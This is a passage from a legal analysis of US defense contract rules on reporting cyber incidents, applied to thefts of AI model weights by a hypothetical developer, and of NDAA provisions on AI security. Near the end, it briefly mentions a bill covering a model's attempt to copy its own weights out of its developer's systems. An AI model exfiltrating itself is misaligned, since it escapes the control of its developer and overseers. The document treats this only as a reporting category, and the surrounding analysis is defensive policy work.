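This protection is limited. After an incident, the office that requested the work can ask for an assessment of the company's compliance. The contracting officer then asks the company to describe how it implemented NIST SP 800-171, to establish whether any control was missing or inadequate at the time. A company with an inflated score has reason to fear that request. But hiding the incident would be a second breach of contract, and the facts may come out anyway if the stolen files turn up elsewhere or an employee becomes a whistleblower.

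### What the department may do with the material

The images and reports can contain a company's own secrets. An image of a machine that serves Larch's model would normally include a copy of the weights. Paragraph (h) requires the government to protect "contractor attributional/proprietary information", which covers trade secrets, sensitive commercial information and anything that identifies the company. Larch should mark this information where practicable.

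The department may nevertheless share it outside the department with:

- organisations whose missions the information may affect
- those that may help to diagnose, detect or limit incidents
- government bodies that investigate crime or foreign spying
- others for national security purposes, including companies in the department's voluntary program for sharing cyber threat information
- support contractors working on incidents for the government

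Contractors in the last group must accept DFARS clause 252.204-7009, which allows them to use the reported information only to advise the government and forbids unauthorized disclosure. If a contractor breaks those terms, the company that reported the incident can sue it directly.

Paragraph (j) gives the department more freedom with information "created by or for DoD", which it may also use for any other lawful government purpose. This category includes the incident report, even though the company writes it. Larch's written account of the break-in therefore has less protection than the disk images it hands over later. DC3 says that law enforcement agencies have access to mandatory reports, but it makes voluntary reports anonymous unless the company consents to being named.

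These rules reduce the risk to a developer's secrets but don't remove it. When the department releases proprietary information, it must try to include only what the purpose requires, but the developer cannot block the release. A developer that wants its weights kept on its own premises during an investigation would have to negotiate that with the contracting officer.

### One intrusion, from entry to day 90

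Suppose an intruder gets into Larch's office network, which is a covered system because a few of the contract documents on it are CUI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | The intruder tricks an engineer into giving up a password and logs in | None yet, because Larch doesn't know |
| Monday 20 April | The intruder copies documents from the file server, including CUI | Still none |
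| Thursday 14 May | Monitoring software raises an alert overnight, and nobody reads it | Probably none |
| Friday 15 May, 9 a.m. | An analyst reads the alert and finds an unknown remote-access program on the server | Discovery; the 72 hours begin |
| Sunday 17 May | Larch reports what it knows and gives the outcome as unknown | Larch is on time; the 90 days begin |
| Monday 18 May, 9 a.m. | | The 72 hours end |
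| Tuesday 19 May | Larch isolates the program and uploads it to DC3 | Larch meets paragraph (d) |
| Wednesday 27 May | The review shows that CUI left the network in April | Larch sends a follow-on report |
| Wednesday 10 June | The contracting officer asks in writing for the images | Larch hands them over |
| Saturday 15 August | | The 90 days end |

The intruder had access for 67 days before the 72-hour reporting period began. If Larch had treated 27 May as the date of discovery, it would have reported up to 12 days late, and the department would have had that much less time to warn other companies about the same intruder.

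Larch has to make the images before its engineers clean the server, because cleaning it can destroy the evidence that the clause requires Larch to keep.

### The separate duty in the cloud clause

Larch's government deployment also falls under the cloud clause, which has a different trigger for reporting. Paragraph (d), as printed in the DFARS, requires the contractor to report "all cyber incidents that are related to the cloud computing service" it provides under the contract.

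This wording doesn't mention covered defense information, so the duty applies even to a service that handles only public information. "Related to" seems broader than "affects". If someone breaks into the system where Larch prepares software updates for the deployment, the incident is related to the service even if Larch stops the intruder before any altered update reaches the service. The phrase must have some limit, or every incident at a cloud company would qualify, but the clause doesn't define one.

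The cloud clause uses the same definitions of cyber incident and compromise as the safeguarding clause, and the same reporting website. Its paragraphs on malicious software, system images, forensic access and damage assessment also closely follow that clause. DC3 asks for more technical detail in reports under the cloud clause, such as network addresses, operating systems and the physical location of the equipment.

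The cloud clause sets no reporting deadline, but the 72-hour deadline still applies to a cloud deployment that handles CUI. Such a deployment is also a covered contractor information system, and the safeguarding clause refers it to the cloud clause for security requirements without exempting it from reporting. For a service without covered defense information, a deadline would have to come from the department's cloud security guide or another contract term. A contract signed since February 2026 may word the cloud clause differently because of the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*.

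### Developers with security clearances

A developer whose staff work with classified information will usually need a facility clearance, the government's approval for a company to handle such information. Cleared companies have additional reporting duties.

Section 393 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting on penetrations of networks and information systems of certain contractors* (2023), directs the Secretary of Defense to establish procedures for cleared contractors to report when certain networks are "successfully penetrated". These networks contain or process information that was created by or for the department and that the contractor must give enhanced protection. The reporting trigger is narrower than the one in the safeguarding clause, because a potential effect isn't enough. A cleared developer that complies with the clause will therefore normally satisfy section 393 as well.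 Section 3330 of title 50, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives the director of national intelligence a parallel power over cleared intelligence contractors.

According to GAO, Part 117 of title 32, the rulebook for the National Industrial Security Program, requires cleared contractors to promptly report actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage, whether the system involved is classified or unclassified. The department's contractors report to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). This duty reaches further than the safeguarding clause because it applies even if the system holds no covered defense information. Part 117 also requires contractors to immediately report any cyber incident on their systems approved for classified work, and the safeguarding clause doesn't cover those systems.

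| Source of the duty | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding clause | An incident that affects a covered system, its covered defense information or operationally critical support | 72 hours from discovery |
| Cloud clause | Any incident related to the cloud service under the contract | None in the clause |
| 10 U.S.C. 393 | Successful penetration of a cleared contractor's covered network | Rapid, under the department's procedures |
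| 32 CFR part 117 | Actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage | Prompt |

A clearance belongs to a particular legal entity, so if only a developer's government subsidiary holds one, the parent company that runs the research clusters may not owe these duties itself.

### How well companies comply

The best public evidence is GAO's 2022 audit. GAO grouped the 1,575 mandatory reports that DC3 received from 2015 through 2021 into 1,443 separate incidents. It then drew a random sample of 168 incidents, enough to estimate percentages for all 1,443 to within about eight percentage points.

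Companies reported an estimated 51 per cent of the incidents more than four days after discovery, and 20 per cent more than 20 days after. GAO used four days instead of three because the records didn't show the hour of discovery. The reports were also often incomplete. In an estimated 55 per cent of incidents, the company did not know whether the attack had succeeded, and in 21 per cent it did not know whether the attack had affected covered defense information. Only about 11 per cent of the reports included a follow-up.

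DC3 officials thought it unrealistic to expect full information within three days, and generally valued complete reports over fast ones. That might excuse some of the gaps, but not sending a report three weeks late, since the company could have reported what it knew and added the rest afterwards.

The true record is probably worse than these figures. GAO had to rely on the discovery dates that companies gave, so a company that counted from the end of its own review could appear to have reported on time. GAO also couldn't count incidents that companies never reported. Companies reported about 230 incidents a year, or roughly one for every 330 of the 76,600 companies that the department later expected to need third-party CMMC assessments. The definition of an incident is so broad that there were probably more than this.

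The Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *Information Collection Requirements; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS)* (2026) gives a newer and far larger official figure, estimating 16,223 responses a year from 1,971 companies and other organisations. That total combines incident reports with bidders' statements about whether they expect to use cloud services and requests to vary the NIST controls, so it isn't a count of incidents.

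Enforcement is weak partly because the work is divided. DC3 receives the reports but told GAO it has no authority to enforce the deadline. The contracting officer is responsible for enforcing it, but may have no way of knowing about an incident until the company reports it.

GAO recommended that the department work out how to get more complete and timely reports. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented because, since May 2023, the department has briefed companies on reporting and offered some of them free security services. Neither step addresses DC3 officials' complaint that the definitions of "cyber incident" and "discovery" are not explicit enough. When the department reissued the clause in June 2026, it kept the same definition of "cyber incident" and still did not define "discovery". It is unconfirmed whether companies now report faster.

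## Whether a theft of model weights would have to be reported

A developer with a defense contract would have to report some thefts of its model weights but not others. This depends mostly on whether the thief got into a computer system that also held Defense Department information. The value of the stolen model makes no difference, and the legal status of the weights usually doesn't either.

### The argument, premise by premise

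Four things have to be true before the safeguarding clause requires a report:

1. The developer owes the reporting duty.
2. The theft was a cyber incident.
3. The theft affected a covered contractor information system, or covered defense information in one.
4. The developer discovered it.

A procurement contract contains the clause automatically, so a developer that has one normally has a duty to report. The main exception is the 2025 prototype agreements, which may lack a reporting term. A developer whose agreement lacks one would not have the duty under it. The duty can extend to a parent company's machines, because a covered system can be one that somebody else operates "for" the contractor. If a subsidiary signed the contract but its parent owns the machines with the best model, the subsidiary has to report a break-in on those machines if the parent handles CUI for it.

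*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* defines a cyber incident broadly enough to cover most thefts of weights. The definition includes using a network to disclose information to unauthorized people. It doesn't limit the type of information, so copying a commercial model counts as much as copying a CUI document. It also includes violations of a system's security policy in which someone may have copied information to "unauthorized media", so it covers an employee who had permission to read the weights but put them on a personal drive. A theft falls outside the definition only if the thief used no network.

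Most disputes would be about whether the theft affected a covered system, and the wording favors the department. The duty to report arises when an incident "affects a covered contractor information system or the covered defense information residing therein". Because of the "or", the stolen file doesn't have to be covered defense information. If an intruder gets into a server that holds both CUI and commercial base weights and copies only the weights, the developer still has to report the theft.

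The order of the steps in the clause supports this reading. A company that discovers an incident must review its systems for evidence that someone compromised covered defense information. That review would have little point if the duty arose only once the company already knew of a compromise.

Copying a file should count as "affecting" the server that holds it. A developer could argue that it doesn't, because the server works exactly as it did before. But the clause would then cover damage to a server and not theft of the information on it, which can't be right for a clause about safeguarding information. The definition of an incident also includes potential effects, and an intruder who can copy one file can often copy others.

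A better objection is that the company decides where one system ends and the next begins, so it could keep CUI on one system and weights on another, and say that the thief affected only the system with the weights. If the two systems are really separate, this is correct and the theft isn't reportable. If the intruder could have crossed from one to the other, a boundary in the security plan doesn't help the company much, because the intruder was a potential danger to the CUI as well. The company also can't redraw the boundary after the theft.

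In practice, the reporting duty is weakest on discovery, because a good spy may leave no trace and a developer that never notices a theft never has to report it. The clause has no remedy for this, since it requires monitoring only on covered systems. But the duty applies once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has affected a covered system, even if it doesn't yet know that its weights are gone or what the intruder wanted.

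The clause refers to what "the Contractor" discovers. It doesn't specify whether that includes a break-in that a parent company's security team finds but doesn't disclose to the subsidiary that signed the contract. A court would probably not let a corporate group escape the duty to report by withholding the information from its own subsidiary, at least if the parent runs the subsidiary's systems.

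A developer might also learn of the theft from an outside source. Larch keeps identical copies of its base weights in four of its five environments. If those weights appeared for sale online, Larch couldn't tell from the file which copy the thief had taken, so it wouldn't know whether the theft affected a covered system. It would have to investigate, and if it couldn't rule out a theft from a covered system, it should report, because the definition of a compromise includes copying that only "may have occurred".

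### Seven cases

The conclusions below apply if Larch has a procurement contract with both the safeguarding clause and the cloud clause, discovers the theft, and keeps its five environments separate.

An intruder copies the base weights from the training cluster, which holds no defense information. Larch doesn't have to report this under either clause, even if the intruder works for a foreign intelligence service and US forces use the model every day. The verdict would reverse if Larch found covered defense information on the cluster, such as a forgotten copy of the fine-tuned weights. It would probably reverse too if the intruder had picked up an administrator's password that also opens the enclave, since that endangers a covered system. (If Larch held a facility clearance, the separate rules for cleared companies would require it to report suspected espionage on the cluster as well.)

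If the intruder copies the same weights from the government cloud deployment instead of the training cluster, Larch has to report it. The cloud clause covers every cyber incident related to the service, whatever the intruder took. If military users have put CUI into the deployment, the safeguarding clause and its 72-hour deadline apply too. If Larch had only licensed the weights to a cloud company that ran the service and held the defense contract, that company would have to report the theft instead of Larch. Larch might not hear about the theft unless the licence required the company to tell it.

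Larch must report a theft of the fine-tuned weights from the enclave. This is the clearest case because the enclave holds maintenance records that are CUI, so it doesn't matter whether the weights contain any. The content of the weights would matter only if Larch had already deleted the records and the enclave held nothing else. In that case, if the weights were not covered defense information, the enclave would no longer be a covered system and Larch would not have to report the theft.

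In the fourth case, an intruder tricks an employee into revealing an office password, finds an engineer's login for the training cluster on the office network, and uses it to copy the base weights. Larch has to report the break-in because the office network holds a few CUI documents. If Larch had moved those documents into the enclave, the office network would hold only FCI and Larch would not have to report the theft. Separating CUI in this way better protects the department's information, but it also means the department hears about fewer thefts.

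If an employee carries weights out on a drive, whether Larch has to report it depends on where the employee copied them from. Larch doesn't have to report a copy from the training cluster, for the same reason as with the outside intruder. It probably has to report a copy from the enclave, because engineers normally reach the files there over a network, and copying them to a personal drive breaks the security policy. But it might not have to if the employee plugged the drive directly into the machine that stored the file, since there may then have been no action "through the use of computer networks". The department's information is just as exposed either way, so a cautious company would report both kinds of enclave copy.

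A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights, by sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Larch would not have to report distillation on its commercial service, because that service isn't a covered system. False identities make it easier to call the rival an unauthorized person, but the rival still receives only the kind of answers that any customer gets. Larch would have to report the distillation if the rival used a stolen military account to question the model in the government deployment.

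Finally, suppose Larch rents its training cluster and an intruder gets in through the cloud provider. Larch doesn't have to report the loss of its base weights, because it doesn't matter who owns the machines. It would have to report if the provider also hosted the enclave and the intruder could have reached it, because the enclave would be a covered system even on rented servers. The provider will often find the intruder first, so Larch needs an agreement that requires the provider to notify Larch within hours.

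| Theft | Must Larch report it? | Confidence | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights, from the training cluster | No | High | Covered defense information on the cluster |
| Base weights, from the government cloud deployment | Yes | High | A cloud company, not Larch, holds the contract and runs the service |
| Fine-tuned weights, from the enclave | Yes | Very high | No CUI left in the enclave, and weights that are not covered |
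| Base weights, by way of the office network | Yes | High | No CUI on the office network |
| Weights on an employee's drive, from the cluster | No | High | Covered defense information on the cluster |
| Weights on an employee's drive, from the enclave | Probably | Moderate | Copying that used no network |
| Imitation through the commercial service | No | High | A stolen military account on the government deployment |
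| Base weights, through the provider that hosts the cluster | No | High | An enclave at the same provider that the intruder could reach |

### What a report would achieve

A report would almost always come too late to stop the theft. Copying the weights takes far less than the 72 hours Larch has to report, and Larch may not discover the break-in until months later. The benefit of a report therefore depends on what the department does afterwards.

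The report would mainly cover the break-in and the department's own contracts and information, and it might not reveal that anyone took the weights. After the theft through the office network, Larch could probably meet its duty by reporting a break-in that exposed a few contract documents, without mentioning the model. The department can ask for further information it needs for forensic analysis, but someone there would first have to suspect that more had been taken.

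If the department learned of a theft, it could warn other AI developers about the intruder's methods. Chris Butera, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has made the general case for such warnings, saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection" (quoted in Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Counterintelligence investigators could also look for the people responsible.

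The biggest benefit of reporting a theft would be to the military's use of the model. Commanders who knew that an adversary had the weights could limit what they let the model do, add checks on its inputs, or switch to another model.

Reporting the theft would not undo it. Replacing the model in military systems would only partly fix the problem, because inputs that fool one model often fool closely related models. The clause also does not let the department order better security on the training cluster afterwards, so the department would have to negotiate for that in the contract.

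### Other duties that might catch the theft

The safeguarding clause leaves any other reporting duties in force, so a developer that doesn't have to report a theft to the department may still have to report it elsewhere. Two states have laws that mention model weights. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft by spies who kept the model to themselves might never have to be reported. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, has the same condition, according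 to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). An earlier version, described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if no one had been hurt yet, and listed unauthorized access to weights as an example. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

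A federal rule that isn't in force yet is the most likely to require a company to report a quiet theft. In April 2024 CISA proposed regulations under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) that would cover any company with a reporting duty under the safeguarding clause. They would also cover companies in critical infrastructure sectors that knowingly provide information technology services to the federal government, which could include a developer whose other transaction agreement has no security terms. These companies would have to report any substantial loss of confidentiality on their systems. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) note in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that this would apply even if the affected systems were not critical infrastructure, so the theft from Larch's training cluster would very probably count. The proposed definition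 of a cyber incident doesn't mention networks, so it would also cover the employee with the drive. But the final text could be narrower. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a post by the law firm Wiley, said in October 2026 that the draft final rule was not public, and Mascellino reported on 10 November that it was still under White House review.

Securities law already requires publicly traded developers to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. The theft of its best model's weights would surely be material to a company that sells little else, but it might not be to Google's parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. In June 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported that SpaceX,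 which owns xAI, was about to start trading and that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI or Anthropic has since listed its shares. The disclosure rule may change. Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, describes a request by five financial trade associations to repeal or narrow it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also planned a wider proposal on disclosure for the fall, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*, but it is unconfirmed whether the SEC has issued it.

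| Duty | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force from 1 January 2027 |
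| CIRCIA rule, as proposed in 2024 | If it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Last reported under White House review |
| Securities disclosure | If it is material to a public company | Four business days from deciding that it is material | In force; the SEC planned changes |

Government-wide regulations on CUI are further along and would require contractors to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). But a reporting duty tied to CUI would presumably not cover base weights, just as the safeguarding clause does not.

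### Whether the department should require reports of stolen weights

The department could close the gap with a contract term that explicitly covers model weights. The term might require a developer to report any unauthorized copying of the weights of a model it supplies under the contract, wherever the developer stored them.

The main argument for such a term is that the current rules produce arbitrary results. Larch has to report a theft from the government deployment but not the theft of an identical file from the training cluster, although an adversary could use either copy to look for weaknesses in a model that US forces rely on. A term that names weights would also be easier to apply, because nobody would have to decide whether weights are covered defense information or whether an intruder could have moved from one network to another.

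Developers can't be relied on to report a theft of model weights voluntarily. A company that is about to sell shares or is competing for a large contract has a reason to keep the theft secret.

A loosely written duty to report weight theft could easily produce too many reports of little value. Researchers and automated jobs copy weights between machines all day, and a developer that had to report every potentially unauthorized copy would send the department a lot of false alarms. Critics of CIRCIA have raised a similar objection. According to Fein and colleagues, several participants at CISA's public meetings in June 2026 said that the proposed definition of an incident would lead companies to report too much and overwhelm the agency with low-value information.

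Some participants also worried about collecting sensitive details in one place. Reports under the proposed CIRCIA rule would describe a company's defences and the weaknesses that the intruder exploited. A government database with that information about every leading AI developer would be very useful to the intelligence services that want the weights.

A developer that must report any theft it finds also has some reason not to look for thefts, and the department's rules don't require it to monitor a training cluster that holds no government information. A contract term binds only the companies that accept it, so the reporting requirement wouldn't apply to a developer with no defense business.

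Careful drafting can deal with the first two objections. The duty could begin only when a developer reasonably believes that someone has copied all or most of a model's weights, which should be rare. The first report could cover only the model, the date and whether the thief still has access, and the developer could keep the technical details until investigators need them. CIRCIA also offers a precedent for reassuring companies. Its protections, according to Fein and colleagues, include a ban on using a report's contents for regulatory enforcement.

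The incentive problem is harder to solve. The department would probably have to require developers to do some monitoring of the places where they keep their weights, which would cost far more than filing an occasional report. Without that requirement, the reporting duty would still apply to thefts that developers discover on their own, and leading developers have strong commercial reasons to look for them.

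On balance, a narrow duty is worth having. The best reason to wait is that the final CIRCIA rule might make it redundant. If that rule keeps the scope proposed in 2024, CISA will receive these reports and could pass them to the department. But CISA is under pressure to narrow that scope, and the department can include the duty in its next contract with an AI developer without waiting for the White House review to finish.

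## The AI security framework Congress ordered in 2025

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, orders the Defense Department to write security requirements that explicitly protect model weights. The act became law on 18 December 2025. The department must develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then impose it on suppliers. Companies have no new duties under the section until the department imposes the framework, because the section gives orders only to the Secretary of Defense.

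### What the department has to write

The framework must contain standards and best practices for both cybersecurity and physical security. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the risks it has to address include:

- counterfeit parts and "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful examples in training data
- tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data
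- insiders in the department's own workforce

It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, so the department could use it to require reports of stolen weights.

The insider provision mentions only the department's workforce, although a developer's own engineers are much better placed to copy weights. The department could still address copying by those engineers as theft.

Under the framework, security must be proportionate to the harm that stealing or tampering with the technology would do to national security or foreign policy. NIST SP 800-171, by contrast, applies the same requirements no matter how much a spy would want the information.

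As far as feasible, the department must draw on NIST's existing publications and build the framework as an extension of its current programmes, including CMMC. It must then amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow the best practices. The alternative could matter because the department could issue a class deviation much sooner than it could amend DFARS, or could write the requirements into other transaction agreements.

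The requirements would bind any entity that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract "or other agreement" with the department. That covers cloud companies as well as developers, and the 2025 prototype agreements as well as contracts. But the entity must have its own agreement with the department. If a company's government-contracting subsidiary signed the agreement and the parent keeps the weights, the parent is arguably outside the definition. A developer that only licenses its model to a cloud company holding the defense contract is arguably outside it too. The department could bind both through flow-down clauses or negotiated terms, but Congress did not explicitly tell it to.

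### The most capable systems

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers are likely to want most. Its strictest requirements must give these systems protection similar to that of national security systems. That legal term covers computer systems the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons, whether or not the information on them is classified.

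This is probably a much higher standard than NIST SP 800-171, but it is unclear what it would mean for a training cluster. Government staff and vetted contractors run most national security systems for a fairly stable set of users, while a developer's researchers change their software every day. Congress said "similar", so the department could accept different measures that give comparable protection.

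Congress also wanted any extra requirements at this level to suit all the department's software where feasible, though they may include parts specific to highly capable AI. The measures that would best protect weights from theft, such as bandwidth limits and two-person approval for copying them, could qualify as AI-specific parts.

### From protecting information to protecting the model

The safeguarding clause starts with government information and reaches the systems that hold it. Section 1513 starts with the AI. It defines covered technology as an AI or machine learning system that the department has acquired, together with "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The definition lists:

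- source code
- model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system
- the data used to develop it
- software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy

The items on this list don't have to contain CUI or come from the government, and no one has to decide whether weights are software, technical data or a database.

Larch can now keep its training cluster outside the department's rules by separating it from government files. Under section 1513, the cluster's copy of the base weights would still fall within the definition even with that separation, because it is the same model the department bought. Section 1513 would not protect a server of sensitive maintenance records if it held no part of an AI system, so the new requirements would have to operate alongside the safeguarding clause.

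| What Larch holds | Safeguarding clause | Section 1513 | Confidence in the section 1513 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights in the government cloud deployment | Probably not covered, though the system is | Covered | High |
| The same weights on the training cluster | Not covered | Probably covered | Moderate |
| Training data and methods for that model | Not covered | Probably covered | Moderate |
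| Weights of an unreleased successor | Not covered | Not covered until the department acquires it | Fairly high |
| Maintenance records that are CUI, before anyone trains on them | Covered | Not covered | High |

### How far "acquired by the Department" reaches

Most of these answers depend on what "acquired" means. A developer that sells access to a hosted model could argue that the department buys only the model's outputs, and that it acquires an AI system only when it receives a copy.

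That argument is weak because the section expressly covers companies that host AI for the department, and hosting usually means selling access to a model on someone else's machines. The FAR's definition of "acquisition" also includes services as well as supplies, and Congress told the department to consider the security risks of using commercial software. The section therefore very probably covers a commercial model that the department buys as a service.

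If one office bought ten subscriptions to a model with hundreds of millions of users, the model's weights would fall within the definition. Similar breadth is a reason not to read the safeguarding clause as covering commercial weights, but the wording of this definition is explicit. Congress dealt with the breadth by ordering the department to tailor the requirements narrowly to each technology and to the tasks each company performs.

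Whether the framework covers the training cluster is less clear. Larch built its base model before it had a defense contract, so it did not develop the model under that contract. But it does host the model under the contract, which is enough to make Larch a covered entity. The best argument for including the cluster is that the list of components includes training data and details of methods. These are rarely on the servers that answer users' questions, so Congress would have had little reason to list them if it meant to protect only the deployed copy.

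The framework probably covers the cluster's copy of the weights, though the department could decide either way in its rule. Larch could argue that the framework is for AI systems "of the Department of Defense" and for risks to the department from using AI, so it doesn't cover the developer's private research machines. But weights stolen from the cluster would help an adversary attack the military's copy, which is a risk to the department from using the model.

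The definition does not include models that the department may buy later, so it does not cover an unreleased successor. Suppose Larch has finished training a better model and is still testing it. Its weights belong to a new system that the department has not acquired. If Larch's agreement promised the department every new model on release, the department might claim to have acquired the successor already, but that would be hard to argue before Larch had delivered anything.

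Some protection would carry over to the successor. Developers reuse code, data and methods, so much of what went into the successor may already be a component of the current model. If Larch made the successor by training the current model further, the starting weights would be covered too. Security measures for the whole cluster would also protect every file on it. But if Larch kept the successor on separate machines, section 1513 would not require it to protect those machines.

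This is a serious limit because a developer's newest model is often the one a foreign intelligence service most wants. Protection that starts only when the department buys the model would come too late to prevent an earlier theft. A contract term covering any model the developer intends to offer the department would solve much of the problem.

### How costs count

Before imposing requirements, the department must consider their costs and benefits to itself, to national security and to US technological leadership. It must specifically weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. Where feasible, it should design the requirements so it can compare the alternatives openly.

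Congress did not give priority to either security or the speed of development. Slower development counts against a requirement, but theft also damages technological leadership. The balance will vary by measure. Requiring two people to approve a bulk copy of the weights would cause little delay, while disconnecting a training cluster from every outside network could delay research considerably.

How the department strikes this balance will depend a good deal on its leaders. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the requirement with an AI strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, which included the phrase "speed wins". They expect the department to favour speed unless Congress keeps pressing it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also gave the department 120 days to update its purchasing process to adopt the most advanced models quickly, while Section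 1513 sets no deadline for the security framework.

Lawfare gives a somewhat more optimistic view, describing AI cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree. Hegseth's own account of responsible AI includes using AI securely. Agreeing on the aim is easy, however, and the two are likely to disagree when a specific requirement would delay a model.

### Section 1512 and the department's own use of AI

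The neighbouring Section 1512 covers the department's internal practices. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems and the models it uses in national defense. The policy must address tampering, data leaks, supply chain attacks and "model extraction", which usually means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

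Section 1512 also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess current practices, identify gaps and specify what further powers or money the department needs. It must also cover staff use of unauthorized AI software.

None of this directly requires a developer to protect its weights, though a department-wide policy could influence what contracting officers ask for. Sections 1512 and 1513 are easy to confuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes the instruction to build on existing frameworks to section 1512, but it is in section 1513. The summary also describes section 6601, which directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

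### What the department has delivered

As of December 2026, the Defense Department does not appear to have published the section 1513 framework or proposed a DFARS rule to carry it out.

| Item | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 framework | No deadline | No published version known |
| DFARS amendment or similar action | No deadline | No published draft known; unconfirmed whether work on a rule has begun |
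| Section 1513 update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | Unconfirmed whether delivered |
| Section 1512 policy | 16 June 2026 | Unconfirmed whether issued |
| Section 1512 report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | Unconfirmed whether delivered |

The department could have sent both documents to Congress without publishing them, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence that it missed those deadlines. A policy or contract rule is harder to keep secret, because the people who have to follow it need to read it. The Washington Examiner commentary *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the June date had passed and argued that the framework's content mattered more than the report.

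The department did issue other instructions on AI during the autumn. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that guidance on using AI to build software took effect on 8 September. In October the department's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Neither appears to be the framework or policy Congress ordered, but the October memo suggests that the department can send its buyers new instructions on AI fairly quickly when it wants to.

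### Proposals for fiscal year 2027

Congress was considering further rules before it had seen the results of these. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the next defense authorization act, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether a final act has passed since, or whether it changes section 1513.

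The proposal closest to the gap in the current reporting rules came from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, their bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department. They would have to:

- report national security incidents, including theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery
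- report material weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- tell the department about their security measures and who has access to the weights
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate

A theft from Larch's training cluster would presumably count, whether or not CUI was on the same machines. But the 2025 prototype agreements might not have met the $100 million threshold if it referred to money committed rather than to ceilings.

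Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill in June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026). Its definition of a "covered incident" includes theft of the weights of "an artificial intelligence model", whether or not the department has acquired the model. Under that wording, theft of the weights of Larch's unreleased successor would be a covered incident, as would an attempt by a model to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. The definition also includes credible evidence of attempted theft, which could produce many reports.

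A much lighter House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), would have the department write guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage, covering staff vetting, access controls and monitoring. This would fill the omission in section 1513's wording on insiders, but the amendment expressly makes the guidance voluntary. Whether the House adopted the amendment is unconfirmed.

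The House subcommittee's draft also contained an AI incident reporting programme, described in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The programme would track incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems within the department, including those that arise in procurement. The draft's sections 1512 and 1513, which cover rapid deployment of AI models and autonomous systems, are unrelated to the 2025 sections with the same numbers.

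Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's reporting requirement as part of the defense authorization bill, so some version of it may remain in the bill after negotiations.

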